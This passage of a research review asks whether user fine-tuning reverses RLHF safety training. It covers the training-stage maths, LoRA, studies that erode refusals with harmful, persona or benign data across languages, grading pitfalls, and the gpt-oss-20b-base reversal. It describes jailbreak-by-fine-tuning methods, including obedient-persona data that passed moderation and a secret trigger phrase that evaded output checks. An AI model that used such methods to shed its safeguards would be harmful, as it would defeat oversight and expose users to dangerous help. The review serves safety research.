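# Does fine-tuning undo RLHF? Comparing the shift from base model to assistant with the shift caused by later fine-tuning

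## From base model to assistant, and what further training changes

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further on new data. Companies use it to turn a base model, which simply predicts text, into an assistant, and to teach that assistant to refuse dangerous requests. Users then fine-tune the assistant for their own purposes, such as summarising medical notes or solving mathematics problems. The resulting model often refuses less than it did before, even when nobody intended that. The users' training may have undone some of the company's training, making the model more like the base model again. Or it may have changed the model in a new way that also damaged the refusals. To tell which happened, we need to know what the company's training changed in the first place.

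### Predicting text, then answering questions

Given a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, a language model outputs a probability for every token that could come next. During pretraining, developers feed the model enormous amounts of text and adjust it to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next, by minimising the average of −log p(next token | preceding tokens). For Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, this first stage used up to 5.9 trillion tokens (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). Pretraining produces a base model.

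The pretraining objective does not reward a model for answering questions. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompts a 405-billion-parameter base model with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model continues with George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar of 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with assistant training, also names Bush but treats the prompt as a question. It gives his name and the dates of both terms in two sentences, then stops.

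Supervised instruction tuning, usually called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), produces most of that difference in manner. It uses the same next-token loss as before, but the data now consists of requests paired with good answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes this step for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose approach later models followed. The team hired about 40 contractors and trained on roughly 13,000 prompts with demonstrations of the desired answer. SFT also teaches the chat template, the special markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. The data can also include refusals, as ordinary examples that pair a dangerous request with a polite refusal.

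### Training on preferences

A demonstration shows the model one good answer but no worse ones to compare it with. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds that comparison. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt, then used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a single score r(x, y). Researchers usually assume that the probability of a person preferring one answer to another is the logistic function of the difference between the answers' scores. If the scores are equal, people are equally likely to prefer either answer, and if they differ by 1, people prefer the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time.

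The language model then generates answers of its own, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big).$$

Here π is the model in training, and π(y | x) is the probability it gives to answer y after prompt x. The first term is the average score of the answers π generates. The second term is a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model, π_ref, and β sets the strength of that penalty. The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the answers π generates. It is zero when the two models give the same probabilities, and it grows as π gives more probability to answers that are unlikely under π_ref.

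*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for penalizing a language model for moving away from its starting point. The reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those it was trained on, so a language model that moves too far can get high scores for bad text. The penalty also preserves variety, because a model trained only to maximize its score could end up producing a single high-scoring answer.

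The reference model in this recipe is the SFT model, not the base model, and that matters a good deal for the question of undoing. The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\;\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. Ideal RLHF therefore reweights the answers the SFT model could already give. Suppose the SFT model is split evenly between refusing a request and complying, and the refusal scores one point higher. With β = 0.5 the odds of refusing become e² to 1, or about 88%. Dividing that factor out again brings back the even split, which belongs to the SFT model. So reversing RLHF in the strict sense leads to a model that already behaves as an assistant. Getting all the way to the base model means reversing the instruction tuning too.

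Ouyang and colleagues also tried adding a third term, which rewards the model for assigning high probability to ordinary pretraining text. They added it because RLHF had lowered scores on some standard language tests, and it greatly reduced those drops. In that version, assistant training pulled the model towards the pretraining data from the start.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) aims at the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the solution above so that the reward becomes β log(π/π_ref) plus a quantity that depends only on the prompt. That quantity cancels when one compares two answers to the same prompt, which leaves a loss that developers can minimise directly on pairs of a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l:

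$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right),$$

with σ the logistic function. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, and the update is larger for pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round.

Newer recipes combine these methods. Olmo 3 goes through SFT, then DPO, then a round of reinforcement learning in which programs check mathematics answers and run code against tests, while a language model grades open-ended chat. In that last round, Ettinger and colleagues dropped the KL penalty because doing so lets training change the model more freely, and they describe dropping it as common practice. People who talk about "the RLHF" in a current model may well mean a sequence like this one.

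### Three descriptions of the same model

One can describe a model, and any change to it, at three levels: weights, activations and output probabilities. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, usually billions of them, and they stay fixed once training ends. The activations are the numbers the model computes from those weights while it processes a particular text. Laubrock (2026) explains in *Represented but misread* that each of several dozen layers computes an internal state at every token position, which can draw on earlier positions but not later ones. The model computes its output probabilities from the final layer's state at the last position.

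Weights, activations and outputs are connected, but a change in one doesn't reliably indicate a change in the others. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, changes the weights but leaves every output the same. In one of Laubrock's experiments, models had to judge whether statements, including negated ones, were true. Simple classifiers could recover the truth almost perfectly from the activations of every model, including the base models. Several base models still answered badly, and post-training (all training after pretraining) fixed their answers. These models had mostly learned to use a distinction between true and false that they already made, although their outputs alone would suggest that they had learned the distinction itself.

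The method of fine-tuning also limits what kind of change is possible. Full fine-tuning can alter every weight. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced, freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and learns a small correction to it:

$$W = W_0 + BA,$$

where B is a tall, narrow matrix and A a short, wide one. A square matrix with 4,096 rows holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8 (B has eight columns and A eight rows), the correction needs only 65,536, or 0.4% as many. On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model.

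"Undoing" a LoRA update has a clear meaning, because anyone who has B and A can subtract their product to recover W₀. But a rank-8 update cannot exactly reverse the change that assistant training made to a matrix unless that change also had rank 8 or less. A user's LoRA run could still cancel the *behaviour* that assistant training produced, since a small change in the right place may be enough. If the run doesn't reverse the company's changes to the weights, part of the reason may be that LoRA's limited rank made an exact reversal impossible.

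### The instruct shift is more than RLHF

Call the finished assistant the instruct model, and the whole change from base to instruct model the instruct shift. The change that a user's further training then makes is the fine-tuning shift. The user's data may contain harmful answers (harmful fine-tuning) or nothing objectionable at all (benign fine-tuning). Most studies of whether safety training comes undone compare the fine-tuning shift with the instruct shift, because the base model and the instruct model are the two versions they can get. In terms of weights, though, the instruct shift is a sum:

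$$\theta_{\text{instruct}}-\theta_{\text{base}}=(\theta_{\text{SFT}}-\theta_{\text{base}})+(\theta_{\text{instruct}}-\theta_{\text{SFT}}).$$

Only the second bracket contains RLHF or DPO, and both brackets cover much besides safety, including instruction following, the chat format, tone, mathematics and code. The format alone may account for a lot of the change. Laubrock cites work suggesting that much of what chat tuning adds occurs at the tokens of the chat template, which pretraining does little or nothing to teach.

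Olmo 3 gives a sense of the proportions, since its developers published scores after every stage. These are the results for the two Instruct models on the safety benchmarks and on MATH, a set of competition problems (higher is better):

| Olmo 3 Instruct | After SFT | After DPO | After final RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, safety | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 |
| 7B, MATH | 65.1 | 79.6 | 87.3 |
| 32B, safety | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |
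| 32B, MATH | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |

Safety was in place by the end of SFT. Over the next two stages, safety scores barely changed or fell slightly, while mathematics scores rose by about 20 points. This is consistent with the training data for the Olmo 3 version that reasons at length before answering. Safety prompts made up about 4% of its SFT data and 6% of its DPO data, and the list of prompts for the final reinforcement learning has no safety category.

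Refusal follows a similar course in an OLMo model that *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) examined stage by stage. The base model hardly refused anything, while the SFT model and all later versions refused nearly every harmful prompt in the test. The paper warns that successive checkpoints (saved versions of the model) differ in objective, data and training history at once, so comparing them cannot show which of these caused the change. This limitation applies to all such comparisons.

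Preference training also doesn't always push towards safety. When a request was potentially harmful, Ouyang and colleagues had labelers put helpfulness first during training, and made harmlessness a priority only in the final evaluation. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) reports that refusals eroded during DPO. If later fine-tuning weakens refusals in a model with that history, it would be odd to say that it reversed the preference training.

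How a model is taught to refuse seems to affect its internal workings, even if the finished model refuses as intended. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) taught three models to refuse using plain SFT, SFT on worked-out safety reasoning, and a preference method. They found that the training method, and not just the data, changed how the models compute a refusal internally. Treating all assistant training as one "RLHF shift" hides such differences.

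Separating the effects of each training stage requires the intermediate checkpoints, which few developers release. Some do not release even the base model. Ettinger and colleagues note that Qwen 3 32B, a leading open model of its size, has no public base version. *Coopshift* (2026) assembled seven model families with public base, SFT, and preference- or reward-trained versions. In four of the seven, including OLMo 3, the last of these is a DPO model. Only two, InternLM2 and Nemotron-Cascade, include a model trained with RLHF in the original sense. The seventh, DeepSeekMath, used GRPO, another reinforcement learning method. The evidence on what RLHF specifically adds, and therefore on what later fine-tuning could remove, comes from a small and slightly unusual set of models.

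A recent base model may already have taken some steps towards being an assistant. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instruction data and reasoning traces into the later part of Olmo 3's base training to prepare the model for post-training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* applied identical SFT and DPO to versions of a model that differed only in the last stretch of pretraining, and the finished models still differed in capability. When researchers measure the instruct shift from a recent base model, they leave out any steps towards the assistant that it took during base training.

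## How easily further training weakens safety behaviour

In 2023 OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta published the weights of Llama 2, so people outside those companies could retrain models that had already been through RLHF. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested whether the models would still refuse harmful requests after fine-tuning. They collected 330 such requests, 30 in each of 11 categories taken from the companies' lists of prohibited uses, and gave them to each model before and after fine-tuning. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The table gives the harmfulness rate, which is the share of answers that scored 5.

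| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples of an obedient persona (highest result) | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The starting rates differ because the team used a different system prompt (standing instructions given before the conversation) for each dataset. The persona examples taught the model that it was an assistant that always obeys. They had no harmful content, and neither OpenAI's moderation tool nor GPT-4 flagged any of them. Alpaca and Dolly are public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers, which a customer might well use without thinking about safety.

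Two models from 2023 are too few to support a general claim, but later studies have found that fine-tuning on harmful data weakens safety behaviour in many other models too. Results for ordinary data are less consistent, and the damage varies with the data, the model, the language of the test and how researchers score the answers.

### Harmful and mixed data

Neither size nor greater capability gave models much protection in two of the follow-ups reviewed in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025). Lermen and Rogers-Smith fine-tuned Llama 2 chat models with up to 70 billion parameters, and Mixtral, on harmful data. This cut the refusal rate on the test's unsafe requests from 100% to about 1%. Zhan and colleagues removed GPT-4's safeguards by fine-tuning it on 340 examples.

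Harmful examples also weaken safety behaviour when they make up only part of the data. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) trained Llama 2 and Mistral models on mathematics, sentiment labels and code. Harmful requests succeeded more often after training on clean versions of this data, and even more often when the data included some harmful samples.

In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) studied data mixtures in the instruct version of Gemma3-4B, which accepts images and text. Their training data paired photographs of faces with racist answers. They then tested the model on questions unrelated to faces or race, 250 about everyday pictures and 150 using only text. The model answered each question three times, a judge model rated how misaligned each answer was from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept the worst rating. The average rose from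 1.37 to 70.71 on the picture questions and reached 41.19 on the text questions. These figures are average ratings, not percentages of misaligned answers.

Gulati and Raval conclude that text-only tests can badly underestimate the damage to a model that also handles images. Their clearest evidence comes from the smallest LoRA update they tried, which scored 39.12 on pictures and only 1.19 on text. Anyone testing that model with text alone would have judged it safe. Some of the gap may exist because the training data consisted of pictures with questions, which made the picture test closer to the training.

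The paper reports a score of 39.12 on the picture questions when only 10% of the training data was harmful, more than half the score with fully harmful data. It gives the same figure, with the same margin of error, for the smallest LoRA update trained on fully harmful data. One of the two may be a copying error, so the 10% experiment should be repeated before anyone relies on its result. The spread from racist captions to unrelated questions is a case of emergent misalignment, which other researchers first described in models trained to write insecure code.

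Mixing safety examples into the fine-tuning data can reduce the damage. When Qi and colleagues added 100 safety examples to their 100 harmful ones, the harmfulness rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo was 23.0% instead of 91.8%. Adding 1,000 safety examples to the Alpaca dataset helped much less, lowering the rate from 31.8% to 22.1%. In every case, the rate remained above its level before fine-tuning.

### Ordinary data

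Whether ordinary data weakens refusals depends a good deal on the type of data. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares instruction-style data, which teaches a model to carry out varied requests, with task-style data, which teaches it one narrow job. Alpaca, an instruction-style dataset, weakened refusal in all 21 LoRA runs across seven chat models, with a median rise of 22 percentage points in compliance with harmful requests. Dolly weakened refusal in 18 runs, and a set of programming instructions did so in 15. Task-style data mostly left compliance within a few points of its starting level. The exception was OLMo-2-13B, where training on school mathematics problems raised compliance by 23 to 35 points. Full fine-tuning weakened refusal more than LoRA did, with compliance ending between 41% and 84%.

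This qualifies the 2023 result quite a lot, since Qi and colleagues' text experiments with ordinary data used only instruction-style sets. But the split isn't a reliable rule. *SafeCOMM* (2025) reports that training Llama 2 on telecommunications material raised its harmfulness from 5.0% to 36.7% on one benchmark and from 2.0% to 20.1% on another. *HyperSafe* (2026) found average harmful rates of 19–31% after LoRA fine-tuning, up from 1–5%, and the worst results came from instruction-following data and from commonsense questions. (*HyperSafe*, like many of these papers, calls the starting model "base". It means the instruct model, not the pretrained one.)

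Researchers now check whether "benign" datasets contain harmful examples that nobody noticed. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) runs its training sets through Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, and counts an example as harmful if Llama Guard flags either the request or the answer. Fraser and colleagues used versions of Alpaca and Dolly without any safety-related questions, and harmfulness still rose substantially in both of the open models they tested.

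They also tried to separate the effect of the data from the effect of training itself. They kept the questions from Alpaca and Dolly, replaced the answers with ones the Llama model had written, and trained that model on them. Harmfulness rose far less than with the original answers, and after the first pass through the Dolly questions it was lower than before training. The training procedure itself therefore does little harm. Most of the damage comes from learning to answer differently from before, even when the new answers are harmless.

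#### Languages

The largest study of benign data across languages is Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*. The team used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, to generate 1,000 harmless training examples in English and to translate them into eight other languages, from Chinese and Hindi to Danish and Irish. They fine-tuned six small instruct models from the Llama-3.2, Qwen3 and Gemma-3 families on one language at a time, and evaluated 357 models in all. The test was SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests on 44 topics, in English and in the language of the training. Here is how often three of the models complied with the English requests:

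| Model | Before | After English data | After Portuguese data | After Hindi data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 30.2% | 65.5% | 72.0% | 76.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 34.5% | 38.4% | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 83.2% | 69.8% | 72.5% | 36.5% |

Training on the same content had very different effects depending on the language and the model. Testing the larger Gemma-3-4B only in English would have been reassuring, because training in English changed its compliance with unsafe requests very little and training in other languages generally lowered it. But when tested in Portuguese, the version trained on Portuguese complied with four times as many unsafe requests as before, the most extreme case in the study. When Llama-3.2-3B was tested in the language it was trained on, compliance fell for half of the languages.

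The Qwen models mostly became less compliant with unsafe requests, including in a smaller experiment with 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions. Their compliance was already high, and a model that complies with 83% of unsafe requests has little room to become more compliant. Qwen3-0.6B also became worse at answering harmless requests, so Hawkins and colleagues suspect that its lower compliance came from a general breakdown rather than better judgement. Across the other models, they found no consistent link between changes in safety and changes in general ability.

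Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026), in *Lost in Refusal*, found a similar unevenness in Tiny Aya Global, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters. After the model was trained on harmless instructions in English, Korean and Chinese, a safety classifier flagged 17.9% of its Korean answers to harmful requests, up from 5.2%. They detected no change in English. When they removed all the Korean examples from the training data, the Korean share still rose to about 18%. A company that tests a model only in the languages it used for training could miss this damage.

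#### Categories of harm

Fine-tunes that researchers make for experiments may not resemble the ones other people make. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) downloaded 213 fine-tuned models that other people had published, 121 built on Qwen3-14B and 92 on Gemma3-12B. They gave each one 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories and scored its responses on the same 1-to-5 scale that Qi and colleagues used. They then compared its average score with the original model's.

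In many categories, the fine-tuned models were riskier on average. For Qwen3-14B, the larger increases were in disinformation, cyberattacks and fraud. The cyberattack and fraud results match the earlier study, where malware and fraud were among the categories that benign data weakened most. On copyright, however, models from both families became safer on average. The paper does not explain this. Copyright prompts are usually requests for protected text, so a model that had become worse at reciting it might score as safer without being more cautious. In many categories, the spread between models was larger than the average change, so the average is a poor predictor for any particular fine-tune.

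The sample isn't a clean test of benign training either. It includes some models trained to refuse more and at least one trained on insecure code, and 17 of its Qwen models appear to be checkpoints from just three training runs. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) also draws on public fine-tunes and deliberately includes models with their refusals removed. Samples like these show that real fine-tunes differ widely, but they can't show how often users damage a model by accident.

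### How researchers score harm

All of these results depend on a person, or more often another model, grading the answers. The simplest measure is the refusal rate, or its opposite, the compliance rate. SORRY-Bench includes a small language model trained to classify whether an answer substantially helps with the unsafe request. Guard models such as Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard instead label the answer's content as safe or unsafe. A third method is to give a general-purpose model a written policy and a rating scale.

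On the 1-to-5 scale, a 2 means a warning or some general information, and a 3 means the model engages with the request without due caution but produces nothing clearly prohibited. A 4 means prohibited content that falls short of what the user wanted. Studies that use this scale summarise the scores differently. Qi and colleagues count only answers that score 5, while *DataShield* (2026) counts both 4 and 5. Yoshida and colleagues average the scores, so a model that moves from flat refusals to polite general answers looks riskier by their measure but unchanged by the other two measures.

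Whether fine-tuning appears to weaken a model's safety can depend on whether one measures refusals or harmful answers. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, scored the same Alpaca-trained models with the SORRY-Bench evaluator and with Llama Guard. The compliance rate was generally higher than the harmfulness rate, because a model can respond to an unsafe request with a safe answer. For the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, the two rates often moved in opposite directions during training. Nikkumbh and colleagues found that refusals of harmful English requests fell by 5.3 points with no detectable rise in flagged answers.

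The format of the training data can distort a score much more. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained models on multiple-choice science questions with single-letter answers, and some of the models then answered safety questions with a single letter too. Llama Guard labelled many of these meaningless replies as unsafe, and the harmfulness of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model appeared to rise from 27.0% to 48.7%. After training on mathematics problems, which have written-out answers, the same model scored 8.5%. The rise occurred mostly because the model could no longer write a proper answer and Llama Guard could not grade its replies sensibly.

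Broken models can just as easily look safe, because gibberish contains no harmful help and so passes a compliance test. When Hawkins and colleagues trained their models for longer, compliance often fell to zero, which they attribute to collapse. Researchers can easily catch both distortions if they also test the models on harmless prompts, or measure how fluent the answers are, as Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend.

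The measured effect also depends on the test questions. After training on mathematics, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored as safer than the original on SORRY-Bench but less safe on a different set of harmful requests, even though Vishnubhotla and colleagues used the same judge for both.

Results also vary with the random seed. Fraser and colleagues trained the same model on the same data several times, changing only the seed, and in the most extreme case the harmfulness scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable*, two runs with the same model and dataset differed by as much as 26 points, with a median difference of 5. In 4 of its 40 combinations of model and dataset, one seed left the model above the threshold for weakened refusal and another left it below. Single runs are still common, but one run isn't enough to establish whether a given dataset is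 harmless.

Nikkumbh and colleagues used human readers to check whether benign fine-tuning makes models more harmful. Three native Korean speakers from outside the team read answers without knowing which came from the fine-tuned model. All three found more harmful answers after fine-tuning, but the increase was about 40% to 75% of what an automatic classifier had reported. A member of the team, reading under the same conditions, had found no significant increase. After fine-tuning, the classifier also flagged 5.5 percentage points more of the model's Korean answers to harmless prompts, so it was partly reacting to a change in style. Fine-tuning does seem to have made this model more harmful, but by less than the classifier's score suggests, and most of the other studies have no such human check.

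### Commercial services

The evidence on commercial fine-tuning is older and more limited. Fraser and colleagues included GPT-4o-mini but kept its results separate, because customers cannot see or control enough of the training process for a direct comparison with open models.

The services have also changed since 2023, when none of Qi and colleagues' attacks triggered OpenAI's checks on training data. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes checks for harmful content in both the training data and the finished model's outputs. Checking outputs is useful because the persona examples and Alpaca would pass any filter that looks only for harmful text. But output checks can miss harmful behaviour that appears only in response to a secret trigger phrase. Qi and colleagues also trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that had a harmfulness rate of 4.2% on ordinary test requests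 and 63.3% when such a phrase was present.

OpenAI's customers may soon be unable to weaken a model's safety behaviour through the company's self-serve fine-tuning. On 7 May 2026 OpenAI notified developers that existing customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027, after which nobody can, according to a company email quoted in the forum post *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*. Open-weight models have no such cut-off, since anyone who has the weights can keep training them.

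### One score, several explanations

If a model refuses 95% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and 60% afterwards, the drop could have several possible causes. The model may have drifted back towards its base model, which never learned to refuse. It may have kept everything it learned in safety training but developed a stronger tendency to answer whatever it is asked. Or it may still detect that a request is harmful but no longer act on that.

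Qi and colleagues took the small number of examples needed as a sign that RLHF and safety training make "relatively surface-level changes" to a model. That is a reasonable guess, but a behavioural test can't confirm it. A few examples could also be enough to move a model into a new state, if the right small change overrides an otherwise intact refusal mechanism.

Nikkumbh and colleagues changed Tiny Aya's weights at random, by as much as fine-tuning had changed them. The share of flagged Korean answers barely changed, whereas fine-tuning had raised it by 14 points. So a change of that size isn't enough by itself to weaken refusals, and its direction matters. The experiment doesn't show whether that direction leads towards the base model.

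*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* reports that a simple classifier can still pick out harmful requests from the activations of models whose refusals have weakened. This counts against the idea that fine-tuning erased the models' ability to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. It is weaker evidence against a return to the base model, because base models may also make this distinction. Laubrock found that they already distinguish true statements from false ones internally. If they do the same for harmful and harmless requests, the classifier could still work on a model that had fully returned to its base version.

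The behavioural studies also rarely test the base model. They compare the instruct model with its fine-tuned version, which shows how far refusals fell but not whether they fell close to the base model's level. Even matching refusal rates would be weak evidence that fine-tuning had restored the base model's behaviour, because the two models may fail to refuse for different reasons. A base model may just be continuing the text, while a model trained on Alpaca treats the request as an instruction and carries it out.

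## Four things that "undoing" safety training could mean

When people say that fine-tuning undoes safety training, they may mean that the model has gone back to being a base model (return), that it has become even less safe than one (overshoot), that training for something else broke its refusals (displacement), or that the ability to refuse is still there but no longer affects the answer (suppression).

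### Definitions

Return means that the fine-tuning shift reverses part or all of the instruct shift, so the fine-tuned model ends up closer to the base model than the instruct model was. A full return ends at the base model. Instruction training also taught the model to follow instructions and hold a conversation, so a return should weaken those abilities along with the refusals.

Displacement means that fine-tuning moves the model in a new direction and breaks its refusals by changing something they depended on. Suppose the instruct shift has length 10 and the fine-tuning shift has length 2. If the fine-tuning shift points straight back toward the base model, the model ends up at a distance of 8 from the base. If it is at right angles to the instruct shift, the distance grows slightly, to √(10² + 2²), or about 10.2.

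Most real shifts are probably a mixture. *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026) argues that the large early phases of training dominate a model, and that later fine-tuning partly pulls it back towards them. In its main experiment, the cosine similarity between the change in activations and a direction pointing back to earlier training reached 0.65 by step 20. That is well above what random directions would give, but the component perpendicular to that direction was still √(1 − 0.65²), or about 0.76, of the total movement, so the model moved further sideways than back.

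Overshoot concerns safety alone. If *s* is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, overshoot means

$$s_{\text{fine-tuned}} < s_{\text{base}} < s_{\text{instruct}}.$$

It is most plausible after harmful fine-tuning, which trains a model to carry out harmful requests. A base model has had no such training and complies only when compliance is a likely continuation of the text.

Suppression means that whatever safety training built still exists after fine-tuning but no longer determines the answer. It leaves open which direction fine-tuning moved the model. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) defend this view in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They argue that pretraining gives a model internal representations of harmful content, and that safety training connects these to refusals. They fine-tuned a safety-trained model on 100 harmless examples and checked which words each layer favoured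 at the start of an answer to a harmful request. The scores of refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but the scores of compliant words rose earlier and ended higher.

### Which of them can hold together

A full return in weights rules out suppression, because nothing that safety training built would remain. A full return in outputs can coexist with suppression, because a model may answer just as the base model would while its weights still contain an unused means of refusing. A full return of either kind rules out overshoot, since a model can't both match the base model's refusal rate and fall below it. A partial return leaves overshoot possible, because a model could become more like the base model in most respects while becoming less safe than it.

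Displacement is compatible with both overshoot and suppression. Training on new material might leave the means of refusing intact but outweigh them, which would be both displacement and suppression. It might also damage them. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports such damage in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after training on only ten harmful examples. The internal directions associated with refusal had moved, so the structure was "displaced rather than merely underutilized". This doesn't necessarily contradict Guo and colleagues, who trained on harmless data, which may outweigh the means of refusing without damaging them.

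The four accounts make different predictions:

| | Harmful requests | Chat format and helpfulness | Distance from base model | Retraining safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return | Refusals fall towards the base model's rate but not below it | Both weaken | Shrinks | If the return is full, as slow as teaching the base model |
| Overshoot | Refusals fall below the base model's rate | No prediction | No prediction, except on safety | Slower than teaching the base model, unless refusals are only suppressed |
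| Displacement | Refusals can fall to any rate | Both survive, or change to match the new data | Stays about the same or grows | Depends on whether the means of refusing are damaged |
| Suppression | Refusals fall, but a suitable prompt can bring them back | Both can survive | No prediction, but a full return in weights is impossible | Much faster than teaching the base model |

Some of these entries are empty because the account makes no prediction there. This makes overshoot and suppression hard to test on their own, which is one reason to combine them with an account of where the model went.

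### A polished answer to a harmful request

*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* gives an example of weakened refusal. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refuses a request for instructions on robbing a bank, but after a short LoRA run on Alpaca, it answers with a numbered plan.

The Alpaca-trained model has lost this refusal, but it hasn't become a base model. It still treats the text as a request, addresses it and organises the answer, all of which are part of the shift from base model to instruct model.

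Fine-tuning may have reversed only the refusal part of the instruct shift and left the rest alone. The model would then have returned to an assistant that never learned to refuse, but developers rarely publish such a model for comparison. This partial reversal is also hard to distinguish from displacement using outputs alone. Alpaca's helpful answers may also have retaught some of the polished style, so training on data in a different style would be a fairer test of whether the chat behaviour survives.

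Capability scores are of limited use for judging whether fine-tuning has returned a model to its base state. When Guo and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA on 5,000 Alpaca examples, its rate of harmful answers rose from 6.2% to 44.8%, while its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, fell only from 68.6% to 65.3%. The training damaged refusals much more than knowledge. But the small drop in MMLU doesn't count against a return to the base model, because a base model has most of that knowledge too. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that the base and instruct versions of this Llama model store facts in almost the same places.

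A large fall in capability is more informative. When Guo and colleagues used full fine-tuning on the 5,000 examples, the MMLU score dropped to 28.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Returning to the base model shouldn't have destroyed knowledge that came from pretraining, so whatever happened to the refusals, a good part of the shift must have been in a direction other than back toward the base model.

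### gpt-oss-20b-base

The best-known attempt to turn an assistant back into a base model started from gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes it as an open-weight reasoning model with strong instruction following. Less than two weeks after the model's release in August 2025, Jack Morris, a PhD student at Cornell Tech and researcher at Meta, published gpt-oss-20b-base, a version tuned to continue ordinary text again. According to VentureBeat (2025), Morris wrote, "We basically reversed the alignment part of LLM training."

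The new model did behave very differently on plain text. It continued "What is the capital of France?" with other quiz questions. It no longer reasoned step by step by default, and it produced material that the original would refuse to produce. Morris also tested it on six books and got it to reproduce passages from three of them.

However, the new model sometimes still acted like a polite chatbot when Morris wrote a prompt as a dialogue between a human and an assistant. According to its model card, *gpt-oss-20b-base* won't function as a base model with the chat template and still seems to work as an assistant, though probably somewhat worse than before.

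Critics objected that this was neither a base model nor an extraction of one. They argued that assistant training had taught gpt-oss-20b to play a character and to treat every text as a conversation with that character, and that the new tuning removed only the second habit. Morris then narrowed the claim, saying that the work had recovered the base model's output distribution "with some error" but not its weights.

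The critics seem to be right about the character, since changing the format brought it back. Morris's narrower claim is difficult to check because OpenAI did not release the original base model alongside gpt-oss-20b, so outsiders can't measure how close the new model's probabilities are to the original's. The new model's web-like text isn't enough to confirm the claim, because almost any language model will produce such text after training on web pages.

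gpt-oss-20b-base appears to combine a partial return to base-model outputs on plain text with suppression of the assistant. A researcher who tested it only on plain text would see an almost full return, while one who used only the chat template would see hardly any. Morris trained it on the kind of text that base models learn from, so it suggests that fine-tuning on such text can bring back much of a base model's behaviour. Fine-tuning on a customer's instruction data may have a different effect.

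### Base models that refuse

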